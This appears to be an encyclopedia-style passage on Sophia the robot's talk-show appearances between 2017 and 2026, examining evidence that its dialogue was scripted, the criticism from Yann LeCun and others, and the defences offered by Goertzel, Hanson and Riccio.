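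Several of these lines look scripted. The replies about *I, Robot* and Smith's music were written for Smith or for someone very like him. The timing of the refusal is stronger evidence, because Smith leaned forward in silence, which would give a keyword chatbot nothing to match. A camera might have detected his approaching face, but no source reports that the robot used one this way. More likely, an operator started the line, Smith timed his lean to fit a prepared sequence, or an editor put the two together afterwards.

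Smith's team may also have lengthened the pause after his joke in editing, or the pause may have come only from the robot's slow processing. A long silence would have looked like a fault on live television, but in the video it made the joke fall flat, which was funnier. The reports do not describe how the video was filmed or edited.

None of these reports names a writer. Riccio, who was the company's creative director when the video came out, lists the video among Sophia's appearances without crediting anyone, although he says who wrote several other scripts. In *Working with Sophia*, Giovanni, an operator who worked for the company from 2017 to 2019, recalls preparing scripts and "puppeteering the robot during public appearances". He mentions a commercial shoot with the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo but not the Smith video, and does not explain what the puppeteering involved.

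Fox News called the video "what appears to be a sketch". Von Aue thought it played like a sketch until the attempted kiss, but still credited the robot with "her own sense of humor". In a short article, Time treated the date as a joke but did not mention a script.

Smith stopped joking at the end and, Fox News reports, thanked Hanson Robotics for working with him on the video. He said Sophia "represents state of the art artificial intelligence" and called it "a learning artificial intelligence" that could show over 60 expressions and interpret language and emotion. Cayman News Service had given the same number of expressions in February, so the figure probably came from the company's publicity. Time repeated "state of the art" without quotation marks, as its own description.

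Smith's phrase greatly exaggerated how advanced the dialogue was. Goertzel had compared the robot's chatbot with Siri only four months earlier, and the best lines in the video show a comedy writer's skill. The robot's face could more fairly be called advanced, but Smith applied the phrase to its artificial intelligence. Viewers could easily recognise the date as comedy and still believe his serious description of the robot.

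### Back on The Tonight Show

Hanson Robotics' *The Tonight Show with Jimmy Fallon and Sophia!* (2018) announced the robot's second visit, on 21 November, and promised new skills and perhaps "a surprise or two". As in 2017, Sophia shared the segment with other machines, including a small four-legged robot from MIT and a wearable device that fed its user tomatoes.

According to *Jimmy Fallon sings ‘Say Something’ with Sophia the robot*, Fallon asked how the robot had been since they last met, and it noted that this was 575 days ago. The figure matches the gap between the two broadcasts, 25 April 2017 and 21 November 2018. A writer could easily have worked it out, so it doesn't show that the robot remembered the meeting. Even if the software did the subtraction, someone probably gave it the earlier date and planned the remark. The robot then listed what it had done since, including speeches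 to the United Nations and NATO and a meeting with the German chancellor, Angela Merkel.

The robot then said that it loved to sing with its "new artificial intelligence voice" and asked Fallon for a duet. He looked amused and agreed, and they sang "Say Something", a ballad by A Great Big World. The request was almost certainly planned, because two performers need to settle the song, key and tempo before they can sing together. It is unknown whether the robot's voice was recorded beforehand or generated by software during the show. Either way, the robot did not have to understand the words or listen to Fallon, as long as he kept time with it.

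Fallon was impressed by the new talent and asked the audience to applaud. Sophia had sung before, though perhaps with a different voice. Riccio describes it performing Björk's "All Is Full of Love" at a Hong Kong music festival in 2016, with its lips slightly out of sync.

The segment also introduced Little Sophia, a small toy robot presented as Sophia's little sister, which Hanson Robotics hoped to sell in large numbers. Riccio wrote in 2021 that neither Little Sophia nor an earlier toy modelled on Einstein had found much success.

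## How the robot's abilities were described and disputed

Saudi Arabia announced on 25 October 2017 that it had made Sophia a citizen. Critics noted how few rights the kingdom gave women and migrant workers. In November, Quartz reported that Hanson Robotics was still waiting for the formal documents.

The news brought closer scrutiny of a robot that most people knew from entertainment. So many people asked Goertzel about it that he explained the software in the online magazine *H+*, about six months after the first Tonight Show segment. In *We're All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot*, Sharma and Cianciolo (2017) objected to giving AI a human face, an objection that would apply even to a robot that improvised every word. Kriti Sharma, who ran AI at the accounting software company Sage, wrote that robots "should not pretend to be human at all", because it gives people a false sense of what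 the technology is.

### Unplanned questions in Lisbon

In November 2017 Jim Edwards of the news site Business Insider interviewed the robot at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon. He says in *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia* that he asked "a few unplanned questions" while Goertzel acted as the robot's handler. Goertzel later said that Sophia ran the chatbot when it talked to journalists, so the interview is a rare sample of what that software could do with little or no preparation.

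Edwards prints fourteen of his own remarks, and by a generous count, eight got a fitting reply. The robot gave its age, said it loved human beings, and explained that it had no gender technically but identified as feminine, all in answer to questions that any writer would expect. When Edwards asked whether it had once said it would kill all humans, it avoided the question by replying that it was full of human wisdom and altruistic intentions.

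The best exchange began when he asked whether it had seen *Blade Runner*, the film about robots that pass for human. The robot asked whether he meant the movie or the original book by Philip K. Dick, and he said the movie. It said that it liked both, but that the story had some major differences. When he asked what they were, the robot asked whether he had ever imagined hanging out with a real-life robot. He said he had not, and it made a face and fell silent.

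It looks like a writer had planned this conversation two steps deep. The film's title leads to a question with two possible answers, and each answer leads to a remark. Edwards's third question went beyond what the writer had prepared. The subject was also easy for Hanson's team, which had already built a robot modeled on Philip K. Dick.

The worst answer came when Edwards asked how the robot learned things, and it replied, "What are your opinions on the Bitcoin bubble?" He had just spoken on a panel about that subject, which Sophia could not have known. Quartz reported that the chatbot took outside information, such as cryptocurrency prices, into account when choosing a reply, so the robot may have produced a stored line about Bitcoin for reasons unrelated to the question. It seemed aware of Edwards's panel only by coincidence.

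The published dialogue from *The Tonight Show* and *Good Morning Britain* contains no such breakdown. This is partly because entertainment reporters quoted the lines that worked, while Edwards quoted several that failed. The television questions were also easier to foresee, and few depended on what the robot had just said. Even so, software that lost track of a conversation after two steps in November is unlikely to have answered Piers Morgan so neatly in June unless somebody had prepared it.

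### What the critics alleged

Sophia's critics made several different accusations, and answering one often didn't address the others. The Verge accused Hanson of making a misleading claim when he called the robot "basically alive" on *The Tonight Show*. It also reported a broader complaint from experts that the company presented Sophia as if it were a few software updates away from human-level consciousness, when in their view it was "more about illusion than intelligence". The Verge credited Sophia with face tracking, emotion recognition and movements generated by neural networks, and said it was "not a toy". But it concluded that the public needed to understand what AI could and could not do, and that Sophia seemed to be "doing more harm than good".

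Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, attacked the press as well. On 4 January 2018 he tweeted a link to another Business Insider interview with the robot, from December, and wrote, "This is to AI as prestidigitation is to real magic." He suggested calling it "Cargo Cult AI", "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI", names that suggest empty imitation, a false front and a man hidden behind a curtain. He told Tech Insider, the Business Insider brand that carried the interview, that it was "complicit in this scam". Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* reproduces the tweet.

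The robot's Twitter account replied that it was "a bit hurt" and that it did not pretend to be something it was not. LeCun answered on Facebook later that month. The Verge's *Facebook’s head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* quotes him blaming the "(human) puppeteers" and saying that the robot had no feelings, no opinions and "zero understanding of what it says". He acknowledged that the puppet was mechanically sophisticated but objected that many people believed it was intelligent.

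LeCun's accusation against the press applies to some outlets more than others. Edwards printed the Bitcoin answer and compared Sophia to an 18th-century automaton. But *Threat or Trailblazer*, a Utrecht University thesis based on 111 English-language online news articles about Sophia, found various topics in which the coverage made the robot seem more competent than it was.

The label "Wizard-of-Oz" is the least certain part of LeCun's attack. An operator travelled with the robot, but a chatbot can pick a prewritten line without one. None of the published criticism shows that a person chose the replies in the December interview.

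Greshko, writing for National Geographic in May 2018, described Sophia's prewritten trees of responses without accusing the company of fraud, and compared the robot's speeches to the mechanical Abraham Lincoln's performance at Disney World. Greshko reported that AI researchers had criticised media outlets for overselling Sophia, but quoted only LeCun's line about magic and omitted that LeCun had also called the whole thing a scam and blamed the people behind the robot.

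### The engineering defence

Goertzel defended Sophia on technical grounds, saying that it combined abilities other projects developed separately. He told The Verge that none of it was AGI, "but nor is it simple to get working", and called the robot cutting-edge in its "dynamic integration of perception, action, and dialogue". In such a system, an error in one program carries into the next. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, in *Sophia is not AGI*, he recalled that glare confused the cameras and that no speech software of the time could handle Hong Kong accents. As a result, he said, the robot "always sounded stupid, because it wasn't getting the right text". He compared the design to what programmers call a walking skeleton, in which they build a crude version of every part, connect them all, and then improve each part inside a working whole.

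Outside experts who had read the robot's open-source code told Quartz that it was best described as a chatbot with a face. Andrew Spielberg, a doctoral student at MIT, thought its biggest contribution was probably "having many different human-like components working together", though he added that others had done each part better. This is a reasonable defence of Sophia as engineering, but it does not defend Hanson's claim that the machine was basically alive, or the use of jokes that a writer had prepared for a particular programme.

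Goertzel told Business Insider that Facebook had no human-level intelligence either. Both organisations used narrow AI, programs built for particular tasks, and he thought it outrageous to call Facebook's AI real and Sophia's fake. He also accused Facebook of using machine learning to manipulate voters, and suggested that critics were jealous of the attention. His point about narrow AI is a good answer to anyone who faulted Sophia for falling short of AGI. LeCun, however, was objecting to what the public had come to believe about Sophia, which had been interviewed on breakfast television like a person and even asked whether it was single. Facebook's ranking software had not been presented to the public in that way.

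The two sides disagreed less about Sophia's understanding than they seemed to. LeCun said the robot had none. Goertzel had described the chatbot's understanding as limited, and in September 2018 Hanson told WIPO (2018), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, that the software gave Sophia "rudimentary understanding" in conversation. The robot had some understanding if that only means matching a person's words to a suitable line, but in the Lisbon interview it showed no sign of knowing what Bitcoin is or of noticing that the last question was about something else.

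### Publicity and the "smaller error"

Goertzel was open about the commercial motive. He told The Verge that it was "obvious" what a start-up gains from massive international publicity. Large Silicon Valley companies were drawing in most of the talent and interest in AI, and Sophia could win a small rival attention that would help it get funding. In The Next Web's *When you wish upon an algorithm* (2018), he said he was happy to be noticed after so many years of little interest from the world. He added that he could not complain too much about people focusing on "shiny things".

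Ben Goertzel told The Verge that it was better to overestimate AI than to dismiss it. For most of his career, he said, people had thought human-level AI was hopeless, and now half the public believed it already existed. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in five to ten years, so he considered believing that it had arrived "a smaller error" than believing it would never come. He said audiences could not follow an explanation of his logic engine, but a beautiful smiling face gave them the feeling that AGI might be near.

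If his forecast was roughly right, people who thought AGI impossible were making a serious mistake. But the argument compares two beliefs about the future of the field, and television viewers were also forming a belief about one robot. They could have been told both that AGI might be close and that people wrote the robot's jokes.

In 2020, Goertzel told Fridman that he would probably have been annoyed by Sophia too if he had not known Hanson, because people trying to raise money to build AGI would find that the public thought it "already works".

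### Sophia as fiction and performance

Hanson himself defended Sophia on more artistic grounds. In a 2018 statement that Riccio quotes, he said that a Sophia limited to "the reality of robots today" could not deliver the truth, because fiction can convey a greater truth. He wanted to build a character around existing technology to show what AI might become. The robot was therefore "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction". Hanson Robotics makes the same argument on its website, calling Sophia both a science fiction character and a research platform.

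Fiction of this kind is acceptable when the audience can tell which parts are invented, but the company's page makes that difficult. Writing in the robot's voice, the company says that no AI is nearly as smart as a human and that people help to build many of Sophia's thoughts. It also says, in the same voice, that scientists tested the software with a measure of consciousness devised by Giulio Tononi and found that it may have "a rudimentary form of consciousness". Readers have to guess whether this last claim describes a research result or is part of the character's life story.

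Riccio draws his argument from theatre. He calls social robots "inherently performance mediums" and judges them by how well they portray human qualities. In his view, a theatre audience cannot know what an actor feels and does not need to, because it supplies much of the meaning itself, as it does with a robot. He does not think a script makes the robot unusual, since a professor or a salesperson also moves between prepared phrases and improvisation. On this view, people who complain that Sophia didn't understand its lines misunderstand what kind of thing it was. Goertzel made a shorter version of the case when he told The Verge that Hanson's robots "disturb and enchant people" and were "fantastic works of art".

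This is the best of the defences, and it explains why the appearances worked even for people who knew about the scripts. Hanson regarded the public's response as a finding in itself, saying in ArtsJournal's *the man building robots that look and increasingly act human* (2018) that it "demonstrates that humanlike form can engage people". But Riccio also writes that the performance depends on the *willing* suspension of disbelief, and people can only suspend disbelief if they have it to begin with. Theatregoers know that there is a playwright, but before Sophia spoke to Fallon, Hanson introduced it as an inventor would introduce a machine, telling the audience that it used AI to understand conversation.

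A later project, *Sophia-in-Audition* (2024), showed that the robot could perform without any such claim. It used Sophia openly as a robot performer in virtual film production. Young viewers rated the robot's appearance, expressions and movement on a scale from −4 to +4, and generally accepted its movement as adequate. The ratings measured how well they liked the performance and did not cover what they thought the robot understood.

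### Did explaining the robot change what people believed?

In June 2018 Goertzel noted that people were asking whether posting clear information online was enough or Sophia's creators had a duty to do more. He called such questions peripheral and did not answer them. He had already told Business Insider that most people didn't care, and that even those who knew the robot didn't understand them still wanted to treat it as a character.

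Goertzel said on Fridman's podcast in 2020 that he had urged Hanson to be more open about how the robot worked. Hanson had not objected but predicted that it would make no difference, because people "want to be drawn into the illusion". Goertzel came to think Hanson was completely right. Even after someone explained the software on stage, he said, people who then talked to Sophia credited it with more agency and consciousness than it had.

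In one of Goertzel's examples, his team invited people in Austin, Texas, to talk to the Philip K. Dick robot without telling them that a colleague, Stefan Bugaj, was controlling it from another room. Afterwards the team showed them Bugaj at work. According to Goertzel, the participants said that Bugaj might have been typing, but that Dick's spirit had been animating his mind.

These are anecdotes from a man with a stake in the answer, and he gives no numbers. The people in Austin had also spent time face to face with a robot, which is a stronger experience than watching one on television. If he is right, though, his evidence weakens the company's position. He defended Hanson Robotics partly by saying that its explanations were available to anyone, but that corrects very little if explanations do not change what people believe.

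Goertzel's *H+* article also came out too late to inform viewers during either of the 2017 broadcasts, and nothing suggests that many looked for it afterwards. The segments themselves gave them little to go on. Goertzel, the robot's chief scientist, told Fridman that he could tell which control system was running over half an hour, but not over three or four minutes. An ordinary viewer would have had little chance of recognising a script in the Will Smith video, which lasts four and a half minutes.

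He then asked whether it was wrong to keep fooling people who wanted to be fooled, and thought it depended on the purpose. A patient might benefit from a nursing robot's warm expression even after learning that the robot did not fully understand. Using a human-looking robot to trick people out of their money would be wrong. A talk show appearance falls somewhere between the two, since it entertains people and advertises a company that rents out the robot.

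The little audience research available does not support the idea that everyone was deceived. Fortunati, Manganelli and colleagues (2022), in *How the social robot Sophia is mediated by a YouTube video*, asked university students what they thought of the robot after watching it on YouTube. The students credited Sophia with only some mental functions and no emotions, and its human likeness was not prominent in how they thought of it. They were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to recruit, so they cannot represent the millions who watched Fallon or Morgan. LeCun's fear that "many people" were deceived could still be true of other viewers.

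The Verge found one example of such confusion in a Twitter user who asked whether the robot or someone at Hanson Robotics wrote its tweets. When another user asked whether the question was serious, the first said they had "no idea".

Dolbeau-Bandin and Wilhelm (2021), in *Comment apprivoiser son public avec un robot dit social*, studied the robot's social media accounts from March 2017 to April 2020. They quote a fan who assumed that Sophia chatted online independently of its makers, but they also say that followers knew they were addressing a robot. According to Sophia's Twitter and Instagram profile, an AI dialogue system and a human team ran the account together. The researchers note that the profile did not specify how much each contributed.

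They call this "ventriloquist artificial sentience", meaning that people speak through a machine that appears to have feelings of its own. They also describe the Smith video as scripted and promotional, though they cite nobody who worked on it. Hanson Robotics never answered their many emails asking for interviews.

### The appearances in 2025 and 2026

Hanson Robotics still uses the talk shows as credentials. On its page about Sophia, the company says the robot is "now a household name" and cites its appearances on *The Tonight Show* and *Good Morning Britain*. The company also acknowledges some scripting there, but does not say whether any was used on either programme.

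Event organisers have repeated Sophia's credentials without the explanation. A speaker biography from Rhodes House in Oxford lists the talk shows and the covers of Elle, Vogue and "Cosmo", and puts the potential reach of Sophia's press coverage at more than ten billion readers, which exceeds the world's population. The press still covers the robot's performances. In June 2026, *Meet Sophia the singing robot* (Ho, 2026) introduced it to South China Morning Post readers as part of Hong Kong's "musical machinery".

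The critics were writing about the software of 2017 and 2018, and current language models converse far more freely.

The old videos still shape how people discuss the robot. In June 2025 the American Philosophical Association's blog published *Flirting with Personhood*, a teaching article by Jada Wiggleton-Little, a philosopher at Ohio State University, who uses Sophia's date with Will Smith to introduce students to the idea of personhood. Wiggleton-Little writes that Sophia's behaviour "requires a level of human input" and asks whether the robot is truly autonomous, but does not mention a script or a writer. She describes the robot's refusal of Smith's kiss as a reasonable response and "a conclusion she seems to have made on her own".

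Before showing the clip, Wiggleton-Little asks the class to list what makes someone a person. Afterwards the students vote on whether social robots like Sophia qualify. Most vote no. They say Sophia cannot feel pain and that its behaviour comes from algorithms, not "an authentic sense of self". The article does not raise the possibility that a person wrote the refusal.
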